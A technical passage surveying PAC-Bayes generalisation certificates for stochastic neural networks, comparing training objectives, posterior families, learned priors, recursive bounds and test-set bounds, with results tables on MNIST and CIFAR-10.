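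A third comparison suggests a stronger effect. Ujváry (2023), in *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations*, used the code of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues to train a network on MNIST with 118,000 weights instead of their 838,000 or so. With the lambda objective, the KL term fell from 11,100 nats to 1,200 and the certificate from 32.8 to 22.9 per cent, but the stochastic test error rose from 7.3 to 12.0 per cent. Ujváry attributes the better certificate to the smaller size, because a smaller network can have more variation per weight for the same KL term. The two experiments also clipped the cross-entropy at different values, so size may not be the only reason.

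The form of the theorem contributes almost nothing to the gap. Ujváry describes a 2021 result by Foong and colleagues about PAC-Bayes bounds that compare the training error and the risk through a convex function chosen without the data. Even the best such function could improve on the small-kl bound by at most its ln(2√n) term. With 55,000 examples, that term is about 6 nats, and removing it from the 2017 calculation would lower the certificate by about 0.01 percentage points.

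### Why training leaves the network noisy

The training error caused by noise in the weights raises the certificate by more than its own amount. With a KL term of 5,144 nats and no training error, the 2017 certificate would have been 9.0 per cent. The training error of 2.8 per cent raised it by 7.1 points, to 16.1 per cent. Less noise would reduce the training error but increase the KL term.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured this trade-off by training two networks on the 60,000 MNIST training images, starting from a data-free prior. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units. The other was a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and so needs fewer weights for each feature.

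The comparison of the four objectives used the same initial weights, prior, optimiser and architecture. Each objective was tested with seven prior widths between 0.005 and 0.1, three learning rates and two momentum settings, and each run lasted 100 passes through the data. The run with the lowest certificate on the error rate, computed by the 2017 procedure, was kept for each objective.

The selection rule chooses a run with a low certificate over a more accurate run with a high one. The convolutional network had lower certificates than the fully connected network under every objective, and the difference was ten points with the quadratic objective.

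Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues observed that the KL term tends to dominate training, so the posterior often cannot move far from the prior. They therefore repeated the experiment on the convolutional network, multiplying the KL term by a small factor during training (0.0001 in their text, 0.001 in the caption of their results). They computed the certificate with the full KL term, so it remained valid.

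| Objective | Certificate | Stochastic test error | KL term in nats | Certificate, KL down-weighted | Stochastic test error, KL down-weighted | KL term in nats, KL down-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 21.7% | 5.1% | 6,200 | 28.2% | 3.1% | 13,000 |
| Lambda | 22.0% | 4.0% | 7,500 | 32.4% | 2.2% | 18,000 |
| Square root | 22.8% | 8.7% | 3,700 | 28.5% | 3.4% | 13,000 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 36.5% | 1.5% | 23,700 | 49.7% | 1.1% | 38,400 |

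(Bayes by Backprop has a KL factor of its own, which was already 0.1 in the first set of runs.)

Every certificate became worse even though every network became more accurate. With the quadratic objective, the test error of the stochastic network fell from 5.1 to 3.1 per cent, while the certificate rose from 21.7 to 28.2 per cent. The training error fell by about two percentage points and the KL term rose by 6,800 nats, or about 3,300 nats per point. Under the inverted bound, a one-point drop in training error offsets only about 950 nats at the first solution and 1,500 at the second, so the drop was too small to make up for the increase in the KL term.

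Much of the noise in a network trained on its bound is there because it lowers the certificate, even though it makes the network less accurate. The KL term also reduces accuracy by holding the means close to their initial values. The fully connected posterior-mean network, which has no noise, still misclassified 5.6 per cent of the test images, compared with 1.5 per cent after ordinary training.

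Under the quadratic objective, making the KL penalty at least a thousand times smaller only doubled the KL term. This is probably because the gradients of the loss become small once the network classifies most digits correctly, so the weights move little further from the prior in 100 passes. With the smaller penalty, the quadratic and square-root objectives also gave almost the same results, as expected if they differ mainly in how heavily they weight the KL term.

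### How much the training objective adds

Weighting the KL term too heavily in the training objective makes the certificate worse than necessary. García-Pérez and colleagues measured this effect by training the same fully connected architecture on MNIST with three objectives and a data-free prior. They then repeated the runs with their correction for the error rate, and again with both the correction and a tuned KL factor. The table shows the certificates on the error rate.

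| Training | Quadratic | Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | Inverted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the rescaled cross-entropy | 42.5% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Corrected to target the error rate | 34.5% | 32.9% | 32.5% |
| Corrected, with a tuned KL factor | 31.5% | 31.5% | 31.5% |

Changing only the objective lowered the certificate from 42.5 to 33.5 per cent. The quadratic objective kept the KL term down to 0.033 nats per training image but left the training error at 30.1 per cent. The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin objective allowed a KL term of 0.065 nats per image and lowered the training error to 17.4 per cent.

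In the first row, the inverted bound did worse than the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin formula, which is looser. This happened because training on the rescaled cross-entropy gives too little weight to mistakes, and the Tolstikhin–Seldin formula happens to offset part of this error by also giving too little weight to the KL term. Once García-Pérez and colleagues corrected the mismatch directly, the inverted bound gave the lowest average certificate, although its lead of 0.4 points was smaller than the variation between random seeds.

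The last row suggests that a badly weighted objective can raise the certificate by up to 11 points, and that tuning can prevent this. It also agrees closely with the 31.6 per cent that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained with the quadratic objective and no KL factor. Their result is hard to reconcile with the 42.5 per cent in the first row, which comes from the same objective and nominally the same architecture. Huang, Touati and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow*, could not reproduce the 2019 results of Rivasplata and colleagues with this training method. Their best certificate in that setting with a Gaussian prior was around 40 per cent.

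The 31.5 per cent certificate is also not the lowest possible for this architecture with independent Gaussian noise and a data-free prior. Huang and colleagues followed the 2017 recipe, which starts with ordinary training and allows the prior variance to be adjusted. They also divided the cross-entropy by ln 10, about 2.3, where Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues divided by 11.5. They obtained 25.9 per cent on ten-class MNIST with two hidden layers of 600 units, but did not test which of these differences mattered. Certificates for this architecture range from 25.9 to 42.5 per cent, and part of that range reflects how well each group searched for a good posterior.

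On CIFAR-10, the choice of training objective can determine whether the certificate is useful. García-Pérez and colleagues trained a five-layer network with 12,266 weights, using the correction for the error rate. With the quadratic and refined Tolstikhin–Seldin objectives, the KL term fell to zero and the certificate exceeded 90 per cent. With the inverted bound, the certificate was 75.6 per cent. About 60 points of that came from the stochastic network's training error, and the KL term added only about 15.

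### Independent Gaussian noise

All the certificates so far assume independent Gaussian noise on each weight, which is called the *mean-field approximation*. This makes the KL term easy to compute but rules out correlated noise across weights.

Suppose a network's output depends on the sum of two weights but not on their difference. Noise that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Independent Gaussian noise also changes the sum, so it has to be narrow for both weights. If each weight needs a hundredth of the prior variance, the pair adds 3.6 nats to the KL divergence. Correlated noise can keep the prior's full width along the difference and be narrow only along the sum. The best correlated noise adds 2.1 nats and raises the loss half as much as the independent noise does.

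Replacing the bell curves with another shape does not remove this restriction. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tried Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, and found no consistent difference overall. With data-free priors on the convolutional network, the Laplace certificates were higher than the Gaussian ones under all four objectives.

#### What the individual variances contribute

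Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, examined which parts of the 2017 method lower the bound. The experiments trained networks with two hidden layers on 50,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using either the original ten classes or the same classes merged into five or two. Pitas compared three setups. The first centred the prior on zero and gave every posterior weight the same variance. The second centred the prior on the initial weights instead. The third kept that prior centre but trained a separate variance for each posterior weight.

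On MNIST, moving the centre of the prior from zero to the initial weights made the vacuous bounds non-vacuous. Training a separate variance for every weight then barely improved them. On CIFAR-10, all the bounds were vacuous. Pitas trained the variances for five passes and kept the posterior means fixed at the trained weights, so the result concerns only the variances. The 2017 method adjusted means and variances together over 200,000 steps.

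One possible explanation was that gradient descent had not found the best variances. Pitas observed that the loss near the trained weights looks like a parabola in random directions, so the best variances can be calculated directly from its curvature. On MNIST, this improved the bounds by 5 to 10 per cent, so poor optimisation was part of the problem. Choosing the prior variances from the training data as well gave another 5 to 10 per cent, but the bounds were still far from tight. Although that choice makes the bounds invalid, it shows roughly how much better variances could help with independent noise.

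Pitas then allowed the weights entering the same unit to be correlated. At low to medium training errors, this improved the bound by 8.2 per cent on ten-class MNIST, 7.5 per cent with five classes and 4.4 per cent with two, even compared with the invalid bounds. This suggests that correlations matter, although modelling them did not close the gap either.

#### Posteriors with correlated noise

Huang and colleagues allowed correlations throughout each layer. Their simplest posterior produces a layer's weight matrix as

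W = M + A(E ∘ S)B

where M holds the means, E is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian noise, and S scales each entry of E separately. Multiplying by A mixes the rows of the noise and multiplying by B mixes its columns. For a layer with 784 inputs and 600 units, a full table of correlations would need about 110 billion numbers, while A and B together need about 490,000.

A second version, the *Kronecker flow*, replaces the two multiplications with invertible nonlinear functions, so the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. The KL term then has no exact formula. Huang and colleagues estimated it by sampling and proved a limit on how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value.

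On ten-class MNIST, with the same objective for all three posteriors, the certificate for a network with one hidden layer of 600 units was 24.1 per cent with independent noise, 22.9 with linear mixing and 20.4 with the nonlinear flow. In the same order, the certificates were 26.4, 26.4 and 22.5 per cent with two hidden layers, and 10.8, 10.1 and 10.0 per cent with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. In the one-layer network, the nonlinear flow lowered both the training error, from 8.0 to 6.0 per cent, and the KL term, from 5,001 to 4,725 nats.

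Huang and colleagues conclude that dependencies among the weights account for a non-negligible part of the gap between the risk and the bound. The gap between the certificate and the stochastic network's test error shrank less than the certificate did, because the test error also fell. In the one-layer network, the gap shrank from 16.3 points to 14.6.

#### Comparing with the best possible posterior

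Trying richer families one at a time cannot show how much improvement remains. Ujváry instead estimated the certificate of the posterior that minimises the lambda form of the bound. For a fixed λ, this posterior is known exactly. It is a *Gibbs distribution*, whose density is proportional to

(prior density) × exp(−nλ × training loss)

In the Gibbs posterior, a network becomes less probable as its training loss rises, and the prior limits how far the distribution can move. The formula gives the density only up to a normalizing constant, so sampling networks from it or computing its KL term is not straightforward.

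Ujváry drew approximate samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores the space of weights by simulating a particle moving over the loss surface. To estimate the KL term, Ujváry ran the sampler with 7 to 13 different scaling factors between 0 and 1 on the training loss, then combined the average losses in a numerical integral. The integration rule can only overestimate this integral, so it does not make the KL estimate too small.

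The table compares the results with independent Gaussian noise. The networks had between 16,000 and 118,000 weights, because the sampling is too slow for much larger ones.

| Dataset | Gibbs, certificate | Gibbs, test error | Independent noise, certificate | Independent noise, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digit | 10.8% | 4.2% | 16.4% | 9.3% |
| MNIST at 14 by 14 pixels | 18.6% | 7.2% | 23.8% | 13.1% |
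| MNIST | 17.6% | 6.9% | 22.9% | 12.0% |

The certificates differ by 5.2 to 5.6 points. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports gaps of as much as 5 to 6 per cent. But the dissertation gives a second figure for independent noise on MNIST, 20.7 per cent, which would reduce that gap to about 3 points.

The Gibbs certificates are estimates rather than guarantees, because their calculation treats the samples as independent draws from the Gibbs distribution, which is only approximately true. To make this assumption more plausible, Ujváry kept only 1,000 to 3,000 samples for each dataset and used the same number for the independent noise. On MNIST, using so few samples adds about 3 points to both certificates.

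The estimates also seem too high. When Ujváry trained on only half of the images, the Gibbs posterior had a worse lambda bound on the cross-entropy than independent noise in two of three cases. The true minimiser of this bound cannot do worse, and Ujváry suspects that the method considerably overestimated the KL term. The real advantage of the Gibbs posterior may therefore be larger than the table shows.

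When the number of MNIST training images doubled from 30,000 to 60,000, the certificate for the Gibbs posterior fell from 22.5 to 17.6 per cent, while the certificate for independent noise barely changed, from 23.0 to 22.9 per cent.

In this comparison, restricting the posterior to independent noise mainly made the stochastic network less accurate. The Gibbs posterior lowered the certificate and the test error by about the same amount, so the certificate remained about as loose. On MNIST, the certificate was 10.7 points above the test error with the Gibbs posterior and 10.9 points above it with independent noise. The other two datasets show the same pattern.

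*On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (2015) suggests something similar in theory. It proves that, under certain conditions, replacing the Gibbs posterior with a simpler approximation does not change how fast the error approaches the best possible as the data grow. The main condition is that the KL divergence between the approximation and the Gibbs posterior stays under control. Of the cases Ujváry discusses, the closest to neural networks is binary linear classification. Even if both errors approach the best possible at the same rate, they can still differ by several percentage points at 60,000 examples.

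#### Equivalent orderings of the hidden units

Reordering the hidden units does not change the function a network computes, and Dziugaite and Roy noted that the bound also does not account for this. Doing so could save 3,240 nats, more than half of the 2017 KL term, but only if the prior is centred on zero.

If the prior is centred on the initial weights, a reordered copy of the network lies far from the centre. The initial weights of two hidden units typically differ by about a prior standard deviation, which adds around half a nat per weight to the KL divergence, or hundreds of thousands of nats over the whole network. Spreading the posterior over the reordered copies would therefore make the bound much worse. The symmetry helps explain why Pitas found the centre of the prior so important, but it explains little of the gap that remains once the prior is centred on the initial weights.

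That remaining gap depends largely on the prior. Even the estimated best posterior on MNIST had a KL term of about 2,000 nats, because a Gaussian prior centered on the random initial weights gives very little probability to networks that classify digits well.

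## Tightening the certificate with a prior learned from part of the data

If the prior were centred on weights that already classify digits well, the posterior would not have to move far and the KL term would be small. Ordinary training finds such weights easily, but the prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. Ambroladze and colleagues proposed in 2007 to divide the training set, train the prior on one part and compute the certificate on the other. On MNIST, this lowers the certificate of the fully connected network from 31.6 to 2.8 per cent.

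### Splitting the data

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train a randomly initialized network in the ordinary way on half of the training images (30,000 for MNIST). The trained weights become the means of the prior. Every weight gets the same prior standard deviation, chosen from a list of values between 0.005 and 0.1. The posterior starts equal to the prior, and they train it on a PAC-Bayes objective with all 60,000 images. They compute the certificate with only the 30,000 images not used to train the prior.

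The certificate is valid because the prior depends only on the first half of the images, so the second half is still a set of independent draws once the prior is fixed. The theorem then applies with n equal to 30,000. It holds for all posteriors at once, including those that depend on both halves, so the posterior can be trained on every image. The guarantee would fail if the stochastic network's training error were computed on the first half, or if the prior were adjusted freely after looking at the second. Choosing the prior width by the certificate does use the second half, but a union bound over a short list of widths accounts for this and adds almost nothing to the certificate.

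Using more data to learn the prior gives better prior means but leaves fewer examples for the certificate, so each nat of KL raises the bound by more. With 368 such examples and a training error of 6 per cent, the certificate would be about 12 per cent even if the KL term were zero.

The KL divergence also depends on the prior's standard deviation σ. Moving the means a total distance d from the prior's centre adds d²/(2σ²) nats. For a distance of 1, this is 50 nats at σ = 0.1 and 20,000 nats at σ = 0.005. A narrow prior keeps the stochastic network accurate, because there is little noise, but the means can barely move without making the KL divergence large. That is acceptable when the means are already good. With a data-free prior, the means have to move farther, so the prior must be wider and the network noisier.

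### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In another approach, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compare with their own, Dziugaite and Roy (2018) trained the prior on the whole training set and then reused the same data for the posterior and the bound. They justified this with differential privacy, a property of randomised algorithms under which changing one training example barely changes the probability of any outcome. A prior trained this way depends only weakly on the data, and a correction term in the bound accounts for the dependence.

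With two hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST, they obtained a certificate of 21 per cent for a stochastic network with a test error of 12 per cent. When they let the posterior fit the data more closely, the test error fell to 6 per cent and the certificate rose to 65 per cent. The guarantee was also incomplete, because their training algorithm, gradient descent with added noise, is private in the limit of infinitely many steps, but they had no proof that it is private for a finite run.

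Splitting the data needs no such argument, and the results were much better. The table shows Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' run with the lowest certificate for each network. The CIFAR-10 networks are convolutional and have about 6, 10 and 13 million weights.

| Network | Data for the prior | Prior's mean network, test error | Stochastic network, test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
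| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 25.2% | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 70% | 21.7% | 21.6% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 50% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 70% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 16.7% |

For the fully connected MNIST network, the KL term fell from 0.138 nats per example to 0.001. The certificates are now within four percentage points of the test error, even for a network with 13 million weights certified on only 15,000 examples.

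The published certificates may be slightly too low. In the last row, the stochastic training error was 15.5 per cent and the KL term was 0.0003 nats per example. With n = 15,000, the inverted bound gives about 17.1 per cent. The published figure of 16.7 per cent is roughly the result of using all 50,000 training images. The difference is too small to change the overall conclusion.

The two test errors are almost the same in every row, so the posterior with the lowest certificate learned almost nothing from the second part of the data. Other objectives learned more from it, but their certificates were much higher. For the 9-layer network with half the data in the prior, Bayes by Backprop lowered the stochastic test error to 22.0 per cent, with a certificate of 86.3 per cent. The lambda objective reached 23.1 per cent, with a certificate of 37.3 per cent. Ordinary training on 95 per cent of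 the data gave a test error of 19.5 per cent.

The convolutional MNIST network behaved the same way. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues multiplied the KL term by a small factor during training, the posterior moved much further from the learned prior. The stochastic test error fell only from 1.04 to 1.01 per cent, and the certificate rose from 1.6 to 3.0 per cent.

### How much data to give the prior

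Dziugaite and co-authors (2021) also reported that training the prior on part of the data improved the bounds. The best size for that part depends on the dataset. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) varied it from 0 to 90 per cent of the data on six datasets, using small fully connected networks. The table gives the certificates for five of the datasets.

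| Dataset | Training examples | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 3,000 | 53.1% | 34.4% | 31.4% | 29.1% | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Spambase | 3,700 | 48.5% | 21.3% | 19.7% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 18.2% |
| Har | 8,200 | 78.9% | 7.2% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Mammography | 8,900 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 32.1% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

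Learning the prior from a tenth of the data gave most of the improvement on Har and MNIST. On the two smallest datasets, the certificate was lowest when the data was split evenly between the prior and the bound, and more than five points higher when 90 per cent went to the prior. On MNIST, the certificate is still tight with that split, because the remaining tenth is 6,000 images.

The certificate also depends on how the prior is trained. Because the prior overfits easily, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random units during training. They also tried setting aside 5 per cent of the prior's data to choose its best version from training. This improved the certificate on four of the six datasets, for example from 14.0 to 12.7 per cent on Spambase. The posterior still trained on the set-aside examples.

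Another experiment used only a quarter of the MNIST images, with a tenth of those for training the prior. The certificate was 11.0 per cent when the prior was trained in the ordinary way and 6.5 per cent when it was trained with mixup, which uses blends of pairs of images. When data are scarce, a better way of training the prior can therefore tighten the certificate as much as more data would.

### Certifying the prior as well

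A certificate computed after a split ignores everything that the first part of the data could reveal about the prior's error. A prior trained on 100 examples and one trained on 30,000 enter the bound in exactly the same way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, avoid this loss by writing the risk of the posterior as a sum:

risk of posterior = (risk of posterior − γ × risk of prior) + γ × risk of prior

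Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, which they set to ½. The last term is the risk of the learned prior, which is a stochastic network, so a PAC-Bayes bound can limit it. The learned prior is itself a posterior relative to an earlier, data-free prior, and a posterior may depend on any of the data. All the examples, including those that trained it, can therefore be used to bound its risk. Only the term in brackets has to be bounded on the second part alone.

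To estimate the term in brackets, Wu and colleagues draw one network from the posterior and one from the prior for each image. They subtract γ times the prior network's loss from the posterior network's loss. With γ = ½, the result is −½ if only the prior network errs, 0 if neither does, ½ if both do and 1 if only the posterior network errs. The small-kl bound is loose for quantities with more than two possible values, so they rewrite the result as −½ plus half the sum of three variables that each equal 0 or 1, and apply the bound to each variable separately.

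The same decomposition applies to the prior's risk, which gives a chain of distributions, each serving as the prior for the next. In the longest chain reported on MNIST, eight stages train on batches that grow from 469 images to 30,000. The first stage has a certificate of 61.2 per cent. Each later stage halves the previous certificate and adds a bound on the difference between its own risk and half the previous stage's risk. The last stage adds 7.4 to half of 16.6, which gives about 15.8 per cent after rounding. The poor first certificate contributes only 1/128 of its value, or half a point, to the final one.

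| Method, MNIST | Stochastic network, test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 33.5% | 45.7% |
| Prior learned on half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% |
| Same, bounding the difference from a fixed reference network | 15.1% | 19.2% |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 13.9% | 32.1% |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 10.9% | 20.3% |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 9.7% | 15.8% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, eight stages gave 24.2 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent for the best earlier method in the comparison.

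The recursion clearly helps within this experiment, but the baselines are weak. With the same data and an even split, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a certificate of 2.8 per cent, whereas Wu and colleagues report 40.8 per cent. The recursive results are also far from 2.8 per cent, and one likely reason is that Wu and colleagues train every prior in the chain by minimising a bound. In the six-dataset study, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that priors trained on the quadratic objective gave vacuous certificates until they weakened the objective's KL term. Nobody seems to have shown that the recursion improves on a well-trained ordinary prior.

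In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) apply the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. They run a trained agent on a simulated walking or running task for a small number of evaluation episodes and record its rewards. Successive moments of an episode depend on one another, which violates the theorem's assumption of independent examples, so they thin out the records. They then train stochastic networks on the thinned records in stages and certify them with the recursive bound. They report that the certificates become much tighter with more stages and are tighter for more skilled agents.

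### How much depends on the prior

*How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about why the prior matters so much. The theorem covers bounds, such as Maurer's, that depend on the posterior only through its average empirical risk and its divergence from the prior. The lowest value that any posterior can reach on such a bound depends only on the distribution of empirical risks among networks drawn from the prior.

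For any posterior, we can group the networks by empirical risk and redistribute the posterior's probability within each group in proportion to the prior. This leaves the average empirical risk unchanged and cannot increase the KL term. Finding the best posterior therefore only requires choosing how much probability to give each level of empirical risk, and no other property of the networks affects the result.

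So if a prior produces the same histogram on real labels as on random ones, the best certificate is the same for both. A good certificate requires a prior that gives enough probability to networks that do well on the real data. The theorem may also explain why the KL term often does not grow with the number of weights, since for the best posterior it is a divergence between two distributions over a single number, the empirical risk. This explanation is only a rough guide for Gaussian posteriors, which are not optimal.

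Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate how much probability the prior must give to accurate networks. To guarantee an error of 1.5 per cent with 60,000 examples and 96.5 per cent confidence, it must give more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to networks that misclassify less than 1.65 per cent of the training data. A numerical version of the calculation gives a stricter condition, a probability of 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ on networks with less than 1 per cent error.

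These numbers look tiny, but a prior chosen without data can easily fall short of them. Suppose a prior sorts the MNIST digits perfectly into ten groups but assigns one digit to each group at random. All ten labels would be correct with probability 1/10!, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. If it sorts them into 20 pure groups and labels each at random, the probability falls to about 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰, which is too little.

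The threshold depends heavily on the bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues used Catoni's bound, which is easy to analyse but loose when errors are rare. With the inverted small-kl bound and 60,000 examples, the prior with 20 groups would give a certificate of about 0.1 per cent, because moving all its probability to the perfect labelling adds only about 45 nats. They acknowledge that tighter bounds would need less prior probability. The theorem also applies to the small-kl bound, so the certificate still depends on the prior's histogram, but the example makes the requirement look stricter than it is for the certificates used in this field.

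### Comparing the certificate with a test-set bound

After training the prior, one could stop and use the second part of the data as an ordinary test set. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the resulting bound with the PAC-Bayes certificate for 14 published networks. Six came from the six-dataset study, two were the MNIST networks in the first table of this section and six were the CIFAR-10 networks. In 13 cases, the test-set bound on the prior's mean network was lower than the certificate. For the fully connected MNIST network, for example, the test-set bound was 2.2 per cent and the certificate was 2.8 per cent.

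This is expected if the posterior barely moves from the prior, because both methods then start from nearly the same error rate and the same number of examples. The test-set bound adds only ln(1/δ), about 3.4 nats at this confidence level. The certificate adds the KL term, a larger logarithm and an allowance for estimating the stochastic network's error by sampling. It would be tighter than the test-set bound only if training the posterior lowered the error by more than these extra terms add.

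For CIFAR-10, Picard-Weibel and colleagues list 30,000 and 18,000 validation examples, which are 50% and 30% of 60,000. But the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had 25,000 and 15,000 left for the certificate. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the correct numbers.

| CIFAR-10 network, data for the prior | Certificate | Test-set bound, as published | Test-set bound, corrected |
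|---|---|---|---|
| 9 layers, 50% | 29.0% | 25.8% | 25.9% |
| 9 layers, 70% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 22.6% |
| 13 layers, 50% | 21.3% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 layers, 70% | 17.6% | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| 15 layers, 50% | 19.5% | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| 15 layers, 70% | 16.7% | 15.6% | 15.7% |

The result holds in all six cases. A second complication is that the error rates in the comparison match the prior's errors on the separate test images, not on the held-back training images, so the test-set bounds are estimates of what one would have obtained from the held-back images. An actual test-set bound computed from the 10,000 test images alone is still lower than the certificate for the two MNIST networks and all six CIFAR-10 networks.

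The one exception was Electricity, which had 18,124 examples for the certificate. Its certificate was 22.3 per cent, against a test-set bound of 22.9. The posterior had improved on the prior, with a stochastic test error of 21.4 per cent against 22.1 for the prior's mean network. In close cases like this, the result depends on tuning. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used validation to pick a better prior, its mean network had an error of 20.5 per cent. The same calculation then gives a test-set bound of 21.3 per cent, below the new certificate of 22.1. On MNIST, the test-set bound was clearly lower without validation, but with validation the two were nearly equal, at about 3.05 per cent against 3.0.

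The main argument for the PAC-Bayes certificate is that the final posterior can still be trained on all the data. A test-set bound no longer applies once the network is trained further on the test examples, whereas the PAC-Bayes certificate remains valid, with a penalty that grows as the posterior moves away from the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give a small example where this helps. The prior gives equal probability to two classifiers, one perfect on 500 examples and the other wrong on half of them. The prior's average error is 25 per cent, while the posterior gets a certificate of 6.2 per cent.

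Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, add that a test-set bound gives little insight into which features of a model or its training go with good generalisation, because it depends only on the held-out error and the number of examples. Their compression prior needs no data split, so their argument is stronger for their own method than for learned priors, where most of the learning happens in ordinary training on the first part of the data.

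In experiments on deep networks, training on all the data has so far had little practical advantage. The runs with the best certificates gained at most a few tenths of a percentage point from the second part of the data, and runs that gained more had much looser certificates. For someone who only wants the lowest guaranteed error, a learned prior followed by an ordinary test has usually been simpler and better.

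### Data-free certificates on CIFAR-10

A data-free prior avoids the objection that the prior did all the learning, but it makes a useful certificate hard to get on CIFAR-10. In 2019, Pitas's data-free bounds on CIFAR-10 were all vacuous. García-Pérez and colleagues obtained non-vacuous data-free certificates in 2025, but these are still far higher than the 16.7 per cent that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached with a learned prior.

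These certificates are at most the first non-vacuous ones on CIFAR-10 for a stochastic network trained directly on the bound, with independent Gaussian noise and a prior centred on random initial weights. Non-vacuous certificates on CIFAR-10 with learned priors are several years older. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also note that Lotfi and colleagues obtained tight certificates for deep networks in 2022 using a data-free prior that favours compressible networks.

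## Testing the posterior-mean network instead

With either kind of prior, the certificate bounds the error of a network that draws fresh weights for every input. Such a network is awkward to use because it can give two different answers to the same image, and each prediction needs one random number per weight. After training, many researchers therefore also test the posterior-mean network, which discards the variances and sets every weight to its mean. It needs half the storage of the full posterior and usually makes fewer mistakes than the stochastic network.

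### Where the practice comes from

Most of these experiments use a noisy training procedure popularized by Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. They wanted to approximate a Bayesian posterior, not to compute a certificate, and they used the KL term to prevent overfitting. In the Bayesian view, the ideal prediction averages over all the networks in the posterior. Blundell and colleagues described their method as training an infinite ensemble with only twice the parameters of one network.

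The largest network Blundell and colleagues tested on MNIST had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. Its test error was 1.32 per cent with a prior that mixed a wide and a narrow Gaussian, and 2.04 per cent with a plain Gaussian prior, compared with 1.36 per cent for dropout and 1.88 per cent for ordinary training. They do not say whether these errors come from the mean weights, one random draw or an average over several draws.

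One of their experiments did discard most of the noise. They ranked the weights by the size of the mean divided by the standard deviation, and fixed the lowest-ranked weights at zero. The full network of 2.4 million weights had a test error of 1.24 per cent. The error was the same after they removed 75 per cent of the weights, and rose to 1.29 per cent after they removed 95 per cent and 1.39 per cent after 98 per cent. A weight whose mean is small compared with its noise contributes little except noise, so most of what the network had learned was probably in the means of a small fraction of the weights.

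A similar step was already familiar from dropout, which switches off random units during training but usually uses one full network with rescaled weights for testing.

Dziugaite and Roy applied noisy training to PAC-Bayes bounds in 2017 but did not report the error of the posterior-mean network. They wanted tighter control over that error and remarked that going back from stochastic networks to deterministic ones "may require additional structure".

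Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues then reported the errors of the stochastic network, the mean network and the majority vote for every training run. A published test error is hard to interpret without knowing which predictor produced it. For example, Huang and colleagues report a test error of 0.92 per cent for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained with a Bayesian objective and independent noise, and 2.3 per cent when they trained it on a PAC-Bayes bound. They attribute the difference to the bound's heavier KL penalty and rescaled cross-entropy. But they also describe Bayesian prediction as averaging the outputs of several sampled networks, while the error in a bound is that of single draws, so part of the difference may come from the predictor.

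### Three predictors from the same training run

The table gives test errors for four networks that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained with the quadratic objective.

| Network | Prior | Stochastic network | Posterior-mean network | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Data-free | 9.2% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Data-free | 5.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Learned on 50% of the data | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
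| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Learned on 70% of the data | 14.6% | 14.7% | 14.5% |

With a data-free prior, the mean network makes 40 to 50 per cent fewer mistakes than the stochastic network. This advantage is not limited to the quadratic objective. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report 16 MNIST runs with data-free priors, covering four objectives, two architectures, Gaussian and Laplace noise, and full and reduced KL penalties. The mean network made fewer mistakes in all 16, by 23 to 51 per cent.

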